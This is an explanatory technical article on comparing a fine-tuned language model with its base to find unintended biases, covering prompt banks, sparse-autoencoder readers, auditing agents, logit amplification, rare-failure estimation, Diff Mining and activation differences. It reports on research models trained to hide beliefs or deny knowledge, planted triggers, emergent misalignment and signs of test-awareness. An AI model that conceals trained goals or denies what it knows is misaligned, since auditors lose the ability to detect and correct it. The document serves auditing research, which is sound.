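But the method can only find features that are in the dictionary. Jiang and colleagues found descriptions for 61,521 of the features, and suggest that the others may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, removed many harmful ones. If so, the method could miss harmful side effects. Longer answers also tend to contain more features, because a feature counts as present if it appears anywhere in an answer. In the shop's case, shorter answers alone would make most features rarer, which could hide a small increase in one of them.

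### Scoring a hypothesis

Both methods end with a list of hypotheses, and some of them will be wrong or trivial. Kempf and colleagues score each one on n new pairs of answers. Let C be the number of pairs in which the judge finds the behaviour more strongly in the expected model, and W the number in which it finds it more strongly in the other model. In the remaining pairs, the judge sees no difference or the behaviour is absent. Then

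frequency = (C + W) / n

accuracy = C / (C + W)

Frequency measures how often the behaviour comes up, and accuracy how reliably it points to the right model when it does.

Kempf and colleagues use an example to show why it helps to keep frequency and accuracy separate. The example has 500 pairs and two hypotheses. The first hypothesis applies to 50 pairs and is right in all of them, so its frequency is 10% and its accuracy is 100%. The second applies to all 500 but is right in only 275, so its frequency is 100% and its accuracy is 55%. Earlier work used a single score, the difference between how often the two models show the behaviour. Here that corresponds to (C − W) / n, where C and W are the numbers of pairs a hypothesis gets right and wrong, and n is the total number of pairs. Both hypotheses score 0.1, although the first describes a rare and distinctive behaviour and the second describes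 one that both models show almost equally often.

The shop's bias would fall between them. Out of 500 pairs of answers to requests for a recommendation, about 29 would have the brand only in the fine-tuned model's answer and about 12 only in the base model's. The frequency is then about 8% and the accuracy about 71%. The combined score is 3.5%, which equals the shift Δ between the two models' rates. So the combined score is still the right measure of a bias's size, while frequency and accuracy describe what kind of difference it is. A real bias can have an accuracy of only 71% if the base model already had some of the same habit.

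### What fixed prompt banks have found

Kempf and colleagues first tried both methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment. They then compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview from September 2025. The table gives some of the hypotheses and their scores on new prompts.

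| Model | Hypothesis | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Makes false or unsupported statements | Language model | 71.3% | 39.1% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | SAE reader | 96.5% | 17.2% |
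| Gemini preview | Uses tables to organise information | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini preview | Uses more table syntax, specifically pipes and hyphens | SAE reader | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Both methods found the harmful advice in Qwen, which was the most important change. The judge picked the right model every time, but the hypothesis applied to only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), so an investigator who sorted the hypotheses by frequency would have found it near the bottom. The low frequency probably reflects the WildChat prompts as much as the model, since many of them don't ask for advice.

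The change in length was much more obvious. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original's. Only the language-model pipeline reported this, but the SAE reader method found details that the pipeline missed, such as a tendency to promote aggressive or rapid growth strategies in business and finance.

Kempf and colleagues checked some of the Gemini findings without relying on a language model. By searching the answers for table markup, they found that the share containing a table had risen from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview. The share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting format for mathematics, had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google had not documented either change. This is good evidence that the methods can find real differences between production models. However, their hypotheses were less accurate for Gemini than for the model organisms,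 averaging 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the SAE reader, compared with more than 87% for both on the organisms. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the differences between the Gemini versions are subtler or depend more on context.

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency. The language-model pipeline usually described behaviour in more general terms, and more of its hypotheses passed the first check. The SAE reader was better at identifying particular words and symbols. A brand name is a particular word, so the SAE reader might suit the shop better if the dictionary has a feature for that brand.

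Jiang and colleagues found something closer to an ordinary off-target bias when they compared Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with LLaVA-Next, whose language component is a version of Vicuna fine-tuned so that the model could also handle images. On plain text prompts, LLaVA-Next more often inserted stray words such as "everybody" and "nobody" (up 8.6 percentage points) and used more sarcasm (up 5 points). In one case, it politely declined a sexual request and then added "nobody likes a dirty talker". These changes seem unlikely to have been intended, since the fine-tuning was meant to add image handling.

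They also used the reader on training data. In 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, a model built on Llama-3.1-8B, they looked for features in the prompts that tended to occur with features in the answers. Mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompts tended to occur with "hope" in the answers. Many of the mathematical answers contained the sentence "I hope it is correct", which Tulu-3 had learned to write and Meta's own chat version of Llama-3.1-8B never wrote. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the data, and it is unclear whether anyone meant Tulu-3 to learn it.

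Tulu-3 was most likely to write the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and this included some coding problems. A prompt bank with few such problems could easily miss this habit. A language model asked to find correlations in the same training data also missed it.

### Letting an agent choose the prompts

Pope and colleagues use a fixed bank of prompts and test each hypothesis statistically. To depend less on the choice of bank, they suggest that an investigator could make an initial comparison, then concentrate on the kinds of prompt where the models seem to differ most. An auditing agent can do this as it works.

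Google DeepMind's interpretability team built simple "diffing agents" of this kind in 2026. Each agent can send any prompt to both models and get up to five answers from each, but it can't see the models' reasoning. It has at most ten turns. It is instructed to start by assuming that the models are identical, to explore widely, and to test any pattern on new prompts, including ones chosen to break it. At the end it must report one difference, with the conditions under which it occurs, or say that it found none.

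One run explores only a small part of the models' behaviour, so Google DeepMind repeated the process 50 times for each pair of models, each time with a different first prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these first prompts, which are ordinary requests such as "What is the capital city of Australia?" The agent can move on to other topics immediately. For each pair of real models, the runs produced nearly 50 findings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the three most interesting.

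Some of these biases would be very hard to find with a general prompt bank. In short stories about a "brave" member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash made every protagonist male and kept reusing the name Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied both the sex and the name. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to give instructions for making weapons, it often added unrequested suicide helplines, but Gemini 3 Pro gave them only if the user had mentioned self-harm. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ended every answer with an extra line break, even when told not to.

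The researchers spot-checked findings of this kind, and they held up. But these models are separate releases, and Google has not said exactly how their training differed, so the comparison can't show which part of the training caused each behaviour.

#### Testing the agents on known differences

The simplest control is to have the agent compare a model with itself. Any difference it reports is then false. Google DeepMind says such reports were rare, and expects they would be rarer still if one agent proposed hypotheses and another tested them.

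A second set of tests used differences that the researchers created themselves. They gave one copy of a model a secret instruction to behave oddly under a certain condition, for example to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words long. Adding the instruction to every conversation could have changed the model's other answers in unknown ways, so another language model first checked each prompt, and the system added the instruction only when the condition was true. The instruction may still change other things about the answers to those prompts, but it doesn't affect the rest.

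There were seven conditions and three behaviours: replying in French, avoiding the letter "e", and using British spelling. Some conditions were true of all 50 seed prompts. Only six seeds used quotation marks to highlight text, four mentioned an animal and none had spelling errors, so the agent usually had to come across those conditions by itself. A finding scored half a point for the right condition and half for the right behaviour, with a quarter for a version that was too narrow.

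The agents often solved these puzzles fully or in part. One worked out that the model avoided the letter "e" whenever a prompt contained quotation marks. Another reported that the model answered English prompts in French if they were shorter than about 175 characters. The actual limit was 30 words, but the report still received full marks. In general, the agents were better at finding the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. An agent's report of an off-target bias may therefore describe a real behaviour but be wrong about when it occurs.

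#### Is the second model necessary?

An agent could also look for anything strange in the fine-tuned model alone. Google DeepMind tested this with an almost identical agent that had access to only one model. The French answers and missing letters were so obvious that this agent often noticed them too, so the researchers switched to subtler changes. They made answers about 10% longer, reversed the model's usual choice about whether to write mathematics in LaTeX, or changed the number of spaces it used to indent Python code. The agent with two models almost always did better on these.

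In one test, the planted change altered the indentation of code whenever a prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models reported that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, but it missed the connection with animals. The agent with one model reported that the model called nearly all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby, which may well be true but isn't the planted change. With only one model, the agent couldn't tell whether a behaviour was old or new, and two spaces is a normal way to indent code. The shop's brand bias would be just as hard to recognise in one model, because recommending a particular kettle is also normal.

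The agents' small samples are a bigger problem for the shop. Most of the findings they report are behaviours that one model shows nearly every time and the other almost never. If the agent asked for a kettle recommendation and got five answers from each model, there would be about a 65% chance that none of the ten named the brand. Even if one did, the agent would be right to treat it as chance. Reliably detecting a rise from 2.5% to 6% takes hundreds of answers from each model, which are cheaper to collect with a fixed prompt bank.

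### The planted belief that both methods missed

Kempf et al. and Google DeepMind each tested their methods on the Gemma model that assumes its user is a woman, but neither detected this assumption.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained the model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with LoRA on 500 first-person questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, where the user's gender matters. Every answer assumed that the user was a woman without stating it. Other examples trained the model to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. To make the training less artificial, the researchers mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers.

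The training worked. On new multiple-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, the model did about as well as an ordinary Gemma that had been told the gender. But Cywiński and colleagues warned that the model's behaviour often looks harmless and is hard to discover from answers alone. A reader who doesn't know who asked has no reason to suspect advice that suits a woman.

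#### What the methods found instead

The language-model pipeline found that the fine-tuned Gemma gave shorter, less detailed answers. This finding had an accuracy of 97.3% and a frequency of 83%. The pipeline also found more repetition and made-up facts in the fine-tuned model's answers. The SAE reader method found that the original model gave more structured explanations.

Google DeepMind's agents reported similar changes. The fine-tuned model usually wrote a single plain paragraph where the original used headings and bullet points. It gave code as unformatted text, even when asked for formatting, and answered logic puzzles without showing its working. In safety-critical conversations, it still offered support but no longer began by saying that it was an AI and couldn't give medical advice. The researchers spot-checked some of the agents' findings, and those seemed true.

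A commenter on Google DeepMind's post attributed the plain paragraphs to the training answers, which looked the same. One training answer, about iron intake, is a single unformatted paragraph that begins with what most women need. The Alpaca examples may also have contributed, since most of their answers are short. The commenter suggested that a cleaner way to build such a model would be to tell the original Gemma in its system prompt that the user is female, collect its answers, and fine-tune on them without the system prompt. The training answers would then be in Gemma's own style.

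The assumption about gender was the intended change to this model, and the short, plain answers were a side effect. In that sense, both methods found what someone searching for side effects would want to find. Google DeepMind argues that the methods missed the assumption because of a problem with the model organism, whose side effects were much more noticeable than the behaviour it was built to have.

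That is a fair criticism of the organism as a test, but the agents could have the same problem with real fine-tuning, which also produces large, obvious changes. The shop's assistant now writes much shorter answers, and an agent that stops after confirming one difference could report only that in all 50 runs. Telling the agent about the intended change and asking it to ignore it would probably help, without anyone having to guess the bias.

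#### Why the assumption did not appear

Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the model assumed a female user when they asked questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?" So either their methods had missed this assumption in the WildChat answers, or it hardly appeared there.

To find out, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how likely each of the 1,000 prompts was to bring out an assumption about gender. Only 57 were rated 4 or 5 out of 5. They then collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from both models and had two judges look for signs that the answer assumed a woman. Both models' rates were below 7% and did not differ significantly. If anything, the original model's rate was slightly higher. A larger test with 513 of the most suitable prompts from nearly 20,000 gave the same result.

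So the assumption was almost absent from the answers, even on prompts that seemed likely to reveal it. One reason may be another difference between those prompts and the training questions, which all came from people asking about themselves. One WildChat prompt was a request for a travel guide article about staying safe in Morocco. The fine-tuned model sometimes wrote "As a woman, be especially mindful of how you dress", but about 70% of its answers to this prompt did not assume the reader was a woman. If the model mainly learned to assume that a person asking for personal advice is a woman, this would probably not affect an article for general readers.

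The judging was also unreliable. Two answers about what to pack for Morocco both recommended modest clothing "especially for women". Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in both fixed-bank methods, classified one as assuming a female user and the other as only giving cultural advice. The two judges also gave conflicting results on which model assumed a woman more often in answers to English prompts. Judging this inconsistent could have hidden a small real difference even if the prompts had been better.

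### How far better prompts can help

A comparison of answers can't find a bias that never appears in them. If 1,000 answers contain no example of a behaviour, its rate on that mix of prompts is probably below 0.3%. But this is very weak evidence about prompts outside the mix.

Choosing the right prompts matters less for detecting broad changes than for detecting narrow biases, because broad changes show up in answers to almost any prompt. When Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt a certain personality, their method identified that personality from prompts about other subjects in every run.

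Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that target behaviours of interest. A set of questions about clothes, health and dating might well have revealed the assumption about gender. But someone who assembled that set would already suspect something about gender, so the search would no longer be fully unsupervised. The shop would do better to use its customers' real questions, which will include requests for recommendations whether or not anyone suspects the brand. It should also give those requests a larger share of the prompt bank than they have in its traffic, since a bias in recommendations could affect what people buy.

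Agents can go further because they don't need to start with the right prompt. An agent that notices one odd reference to women can ask ten more questions about clothes. There is some evidence that this helps. In Anthropic's *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, the most effective tools overall had another model write varied prompts. But an agent still needs a first hint, and Google DeepMind's agents apparently never got one about gender in 50 attempts.

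An auditor can also get more revealing text out of a model than ordinary questions produce. Cywiński and colleagues had most success with prefilling, in which the auditor writes the beginning of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. It was also effective to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to deny the secret may not apply. Both techniques need only text, although many commercial services don't let customers use either. But in these tests, the auditor already knew that the model had learned the user's gender and only had to guess which one. Someone who doesn't know what the secret is about would have to try many openings, and the model may not be able to describe an accidental bias at all.

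Rare behaviours take many samples to find, even with good prompts. Investigators who can see the token probabilities can reduce the number needed, for example by exaggerating the difference between the two models while sampling.

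## What do token probabilities show that the answers do not?

An answer shows only the token the model sampled at each position. The probabilities cover every token it could have sampled, so they can reveal a change that would take thousands of answers to notice.

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant to suggest a kettle, and the answer so far is "I'd recommend the". The brand's probability of coming next might be 2.5% in the base model and 6% in the fine-tuned one. Running each model once gives both numbers, while estimating them from answers takes hundreds of samples. The advantage is much larger for rarer tokens. A token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 is ten times as likely as before, but an investigator would still see it only about once in 10,000 samples. Some chatbots would never write it, because a common setting called top-p discards the least likely tokens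 before sampling.

These probabilities apply only after that exact wording, but the assistant might instead name the brand in its first word or after "Most customers like". The overall rate at which it names the brand is a sum over every possible answer, and there are too many to add up. Probabilities are therefore better for finding a change than for measuring how often customers will see it.

Chauvin and colleagues detected changes to language models using log-probabilities from a single token position. They sent each model the prompt "x", asked for one token in reply, and recorded the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so they averaged ten requests per model and measured the gap between the two models' averages. They then checked how often randomly regrouping the requests gave a gap at least as large. On 290 altered versions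 of five open models, the size of this gap separated changed models from unchanged ones with a score of 0.915, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that compared 50-token answers to 25 prompts scored 0.670. The log-probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect.

But this test only shows that something has changed, which the shop already knows because it fine-tuned the model. To find a bias, an investigator has to turn the probabilities into something readable, either by exaggerating the changes until they appear in answers or by listing the tokens whose probability rose the most.

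### Exaggerating what fine-tuning changed

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced logit diff amplification in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each position, both models compute their logits for the next token, and the method combines them:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

Here "before" is a token's logit in the base model, "after" is its logit in the fine-tuned model, and α is a positive number that sets the strength of the amplification. The method samples the next token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text that both models read, and repeats.

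The effect on probabilities follows from the formula for turning logits into probabilities. A token's probability is proportional to exp(logit), so exp(after) is proportional to p_after, and exp(α(after − before)) is proportional to (p_after / p_before)^α. Multiplying the two gives

p_amplified ∝ p_after × (p_after / p_before)^α

Each token's new probability is its fine-tuned probability multiplied by a factor that depends on how much fine-tuning raised or lowered it. The token that rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001 has a ratio of 10, so it reaches about 0.001 at α = 1 and about 0.01 at α = 2, before the final step of normalisation, which scales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Normalisation makes little difference here if fine-tuning hardly changed the other tokens' probabilities.

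The brand's probability rose from 2.5% to 6%, a factor of 2.4. If all the other tokens fell by the same proportion, amplification would raise the brand's probability after normalisation to about 14% at α = 1 and 28% at α = 2. An auditing agent that collected five answers at this point would have an 81% chance of seeing the brand at least once at α = 2, compared with 27% without amplification.

Small changes in token probabilities also multiply over a whole answer. If fine-tuning made each token of a 30-token answer 1.5 times as likely, then even at α = 0.3 the whole answer would become 1.5^(0.3 × 30), or about 38, times as likely before normalisation.

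The method amplifies the intended change as well. The shop's assistant would become even terser, and at high α it might stop recommending anything.

#### What amplification has found

Aranguri and McGrath at Goodfire tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training data makes a model behave badly elsewhere. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked an unrelated question from someone who had had enough of their husband. When 5% of the advice was bad, an LLM judge classified 1 in 10,000 answers as harmful. Amplification at α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples or about 90 amplified ones.

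This gain is useful because real datasets are more likely to contain a few bad examples than to consist entirely of them. The amplified answers also remained readable. But the judge used a broad definition of harm, which covered both an answer that suggested getting a gun and one that only recommended building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

Amplification can also reveal a problem early enough in training for a developer to stop the run. Goodfire compared OLMo 2 1B before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using one prompt that asked the model to say something harmful about a birthday party. The original model refused in all 50,000 samples, while the fully trained one complied about once in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still never complied in 50,000 ordinary samples, but with amplification it complied once in 25.

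The OLMo experiment used α = 20, compared with 0.3 in the medical experiment. The effect depends on α multiplied by the logit difference, and 5% of a training run produces only small differences. α should be lower as training continues and the differences grow, because too much amplification makes the text incoherent. An investigator can try several values and read some answers at each.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that Anthropic used the method on a production model, comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4 and with an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The amplified model more often said that a scenario looked like a test, sometimes when the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not mentioned it. This suggests that the ordinary model's logits contained some information about being tested that didn't appear in its answers.

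On other evaluation datasets, the most noticeable effect was bluntness. When a user stated something false, the amplified model sometimes began with a "reality check". Anthropic thinks this probably came from training the model to be less sycophantic, and that taking such training too far could make it rude. An unsupervised search should find this kind of side effect, but finding it doesn't mean the released model was rude.

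Other methods make differences in the logits easier to see. *Distill to Detect* (2026) covers hidden preferences for brands, so it is particularly relevant to the shop. It trains a short artificial prefix to reproduce the difference between a suspected model and its base. This amplifies the preference until it appears in the text. Adversarial decoding, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies logit differences.

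### Estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs

Goodfire warns that amplification can detect behaviours but cannot measure how common they are, because very different changes can look the same after amplification. At α = 1, a token whose probability rose from 0.00001 to 0.0001 in fine-tuning reaches about 0.001. So does a token that rose from 0.0000001 to 0.00001, even though it is ten times rarer in the fine-tuned model. To find out whether customers will ever see a behaviour, the shop has to test the fine-tuned model without amplification.

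Researchers can count how often a behaviour occurs if it appears in 6% of answers, but if it appears once in 50,000, counting requires a very large number of answers. They have developed two ways to estimate such low rates from a model in which the behaviour is more common.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model fails. It samples answers from a modified model that fails more often, then weights each failure by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the modified model. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely in the modified model counts as one thousandth of a failure. The sum of the weights divided by the number of samples gives the estimated failure rate of the original model. The modified model has to produce the same kinds of failure as the original, which is difficult to achieve.

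The other approach measures the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolates to where they are rare. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) developed an efficient version in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In their main example, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through running time. The model fails if it uses an ordinary equality test. Two thousand samples from either the original or the fine-tuned model typically contain no failures, so they don't show whether the training helped.

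Because fine-tuning was meant to suppress this failure, Reichherzer and colleagues amplify in the opposite direction. On their scale, the fine-tuned model is at α = −1 and the base model at α = 0, and higher values move further away from the fine-tuned model. They then proceed as follows:

1. They sample a small batch at each of several values of α and measure how far the token probabilities have moved from the base model's. This requires no judging of answers. They use it to choose a value, α*, where failures should be common but the logarithm of the failure rate is still rising in roughly a straight line.
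2. At α*, they sample 1,024 new answers and have a fixed test identify the failures.
3. They calculate the slope of the line, s, from the failures' token probabilities. For each failure, they work out how quickly its log-probability rises with α, and s is the average.
4. They extend the line to the target value β, using log P(β) ≈ log P(α*) + (β − α*)s, where P is the failure rate.

In the example, α* was 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 answers (12%) failed. The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from α*. If the slope were 1.5, its estimated failure rate would be 0.12 × exp(−5.5 × 1.5), or about 3 in 100,000. Measuring such a rate directly can take hundreds of thousands of samples.

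Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 estimates with direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method worked for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Its larger errors included one estimate about eight times too low and another five times too high.

Importance sampling on the same answers was usually more accurate than extrapolation when the amplified model reproduced nearly all the relevant failures. In one task where the amplified model reproduced none of them, importance sampling underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 80, while extrapolation overestimated it by 31%. An investigator can't tell which situation applies without collecting many failures from the original model, but a large disagreement between the two estimates is a warning sign.

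The evidence so far comes only from short coding tasks with one model. Values of α can't be compared between fine-tunes, since a strength of 2 may be a small change for one and a huge change for another. Someone also has to define the failure before the method can estimate its rate, so it is useful after an unsupervised search has found something. For a bias that fine-tuning strengthened, the amplification would have to go beyond the fine-tuned model instead of back through the base model.

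### Finding the words that gained most

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits without generating any text. Both models read the same passages, usually ordinary web pages that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each position, the method calculates every token v's change in logit for the text so far, x:

Δᵛ(x) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the base model

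Top-K aggregation takes the K tokens with the largest increases at each position, counts how often each token makes this list across all positions, and reports the K tokens with the highest counts. Reasonable settings are 1,000 passages, the first 30 positions of each, and K = 100, so each token can appear in up to 30,000 lists.

Here is a tiny invented example, with three positions, five possible tokens and K = 2.

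| Text so far | The brand | kettle | Yes | Paris | seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather on Tuesday was | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| She opened the | +1.1 | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| In 1987 the company | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0.0 | +0.5 |

The two largest increases are for Paris and the brand in the first row, the brand and "kettle" in the second, and "Yes" and the brand in the third. The brand is therefore counted three times, and Paris, "kettle" and "Yes" once each. Ranking by average increase would have put Paris first because of one large value. Kocher and colleagues found that simple averages often gave noisy results or none.

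None of these changes would be visible in an answer. A logit increase of 0.9 multiplies a token's odds by about 2.5 relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. If the brand had a one-in-ten-million chance of following "The weather on Tuesday was" before the increase, it would still almost never appear there. Diff Mining can detect the change because it ranks tokens by how much they gained, even if they remain very unlikely.

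This works only if fine-tuning affects token probabilities in unrelated contexts, which it sometimes does very consistently. Kocher and colleagues studied a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on documents containing false facts about baking cakes. The logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 positions on ordinary web text, by an average of 2.94. But the logit of "Applied", which has no obvious connection to cakes, also rose in about two thirds of positions, so a frequent increase alone doesn't show what the training was about.

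Diff Mining also detected a preference for cats that a model had acquired through subliminal learning, from training data that contained only numbers. The top tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", mixed with meaningless fragments of code.

#### Separating several changes

A single list mixes everything that fine-tuning changed. To separate the changes, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique that can also sort documents into topics. They build a matrix M with one row per position and one column per token, keeping only the largest increases in each row and setting the rest to zero. Then they look for two smaller matrices with no negative entries such that

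M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, which gives a weight to every token. Each row of W shows how strongly each topic is present at one position.

Suppose the columns are the brand, "kettle", "Yes" and "No", and three positions have the increases (2, 1, 0, 0), (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3). Two topics can reproduce these rows exactly. One is (2, 1, 0, 0), with weights of 1, 2 and 0 at the three positions, and the other is (0, 0, 1, 1), with weights of 0, 0 and 3. The first contains the brand bias, while the second probably comes from the shop's intended change, since short answers often begin with "Yes" or "No". Real data would separate less cleanly, but the topics could still help someone notice the brand among the effects of brevity.

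Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about cakes and about comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another had words such as "Script", "Code" and "Source", along with a stray "Cake". A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from headings in the training documents. The last two were mainly word endings and miscellaneous capitalised words. The method separated the two subjects, but someone who didn't know them would have had to decide which of the five topics mattered.

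### How well Diff Mining works

Narrowly fine-tuned test models can be unrealistically easy to detect because all their training data is about one subject. Kocher and colleagues made detection harder by mixing the cake documents with up to twice as much ordinary text. They compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens, a method for finding clues in the models' activations, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025).

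Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every mixture. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 described the training more accurately when it had these tokens than when it had the other method's results or could only question the models. The comparison used one family of small models and one subject, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

In many cases, the added text had a side effect: pornographic and vulgar tokens also became more likely. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the base model's earlier training had suppressed such words and that further training on web text brought them back. If so, Diff Mining detected a weakening of that earlier suppression.

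#### A model with 52 planted biases

The most demanding test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had built for an auditing exercise. They had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, and then to hide them. One was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't suit the dish.

In a single unsupervised pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 planted beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, was among the tokens with the largest increases at 14.9% of positions, and "chocolate" was at 12.5%. The list also included "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements, all of which match planted beliefs. The top tokens were different spellings of "AI", the subject of all 52 beliefs.

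However, the count covers tokens that match a known list, and Kocher and colleagues report no control model for it. With 52 beliefs on so many subjects, some matches could be coincidences. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are convincing because there is little other reason for them to rise so often in unrelated text. "Math" and "population" are less convincing, particularly when "for", "in" and "to" are also on the list. Running the same comparison on a Llama model fine-tuned on neutral data would show how many of these words appear anyway.

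Changing the text that the models read revealed other beliefs. With a multilingual collection, "color" rose to first place and "verde" and "rosa" also appeared, which matches a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour word. With school mathematics problems, "odds" and "probability" appeared, which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. The choice of text can therefore hide a bias, as a prompt bank can. The shop should run the method on its customers' messages as well as on web pages, because a preference that only affects recommendations may have little effect on the token probabilities in an article about the weather.

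### What the shop would need, and what it would learn

Subtracting one model's logits from the other's requires both models to use the same tokenizer, the component that divides text into tokens. A fine-tuned model normally inherits its base model's tokenizer, so this isn't a problem for the shop. It would be a problem for someone comparing models from different companies, although methods for matching tokens between models may eventually help.

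Access is a bigger problem for outsiders. Diff Mining can use log-probabilities instead of logits, since converting one to the other shifts every token at a position by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But many of its most useful tokens are very unlikely, and commercial services that return log-probabilities show only the top few. If the two models' top five tokens are mostly different, few tokens can be compared. Amplification has the same problem because it needs both models' values for each candidate token. The shop has both sets of weights, so it can calculate all these values.

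The results would still need interpreting. "Chocolate" doesn't show that the model believes reward models favour recipes containing it, and "Kotlin" doesn't show which coding style the model believes they penalise. If the shop found the brand's name on its list, the assistant might be recommending the brand, warning customers about it or just discussing it more. The name might also be hard to recognise if the tokenizer splits it into several pieces.

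Top-K aggregation reports only tokens that gained probability. The shop could look for a brand that the assistant has learned to avoid by swapping the two models and running the method again. Some biases, such as a tendency to recommend whichever product appears first in a list, may not have a characteristic word in either direction.

A suspicious word makes the next step much easier because it gives the shop an idea of what to ask. The shop could give both models several hundred requests for recommendations, without amplification, and count how often each model mentions the brand and how often it recommends the brand.

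## What do internal activations reveal?

Diff Mining could miss a bias that has no characteristic word, but even such a bias must change the model's internal calculations before it can change an answer. Investigators therefore also give both models the same text and compare their activations, usually at a middle layer.

This comparison uses the activations of the two models under study, whereas the SAE reader method runs a third model over finished answers. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a given direction in the activations usually keeps roughly the same meaning. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's therefore makes sense, which it would not for two models trained separately from scratch.

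An investigator needs separate evidence to claim that a feature changed during fine-tuning, that it has a readable label such as "kitchen appliances", and that it causes the bias.

### Averaging the difference over unrelated text

The simplest method is the Activation Difference Lens, from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It works like this:

1. Both models read 10,000 ordinary web texts. At each of the first five tokens, the method subtracts the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's.
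2. It averages the differences at each position over all the texts, which leaves five vectors.
3. It translates each vector into words. One technique, the logit lens, treats the vector as if it came from the model's last layer and reads off the tokens it would favour. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into the model while it processes a prompt that repeats one word after another, and checks which word the model writes next. Patchscope gave better results.
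4. It adds a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday prompts. The multiple is as large as possible without making the answers incoherent.

Averaging the activation differences across texts keeps the changes that fine-tuning makes consistently and cancels much of the rest. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and the differences on three texts were (1.0, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (0.9, 0.1). Their average is (1.0, 0.0). It keeps the increase in the first number, which was similar on every text, but hides the changes in the second, which rose on two texts and fell on the other.

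The results can be easy to interpret. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model offered a "cozy cat coffee". A model trained on risky financial advice responded to the same request with text about high-growth stocks.

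The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms, built from seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from artificial documents, six had learned bad advice that caused emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat model. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model's training had been about. Some versions of the agent received the translated words and the steered answers, while others could only compare ordinary answers. A language model given the correct answer graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

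| What the agent could use | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts of its own | 91% of organisms | 30% |
| Activation differences and no prompts of its own | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts of its own | 39% | 1% |

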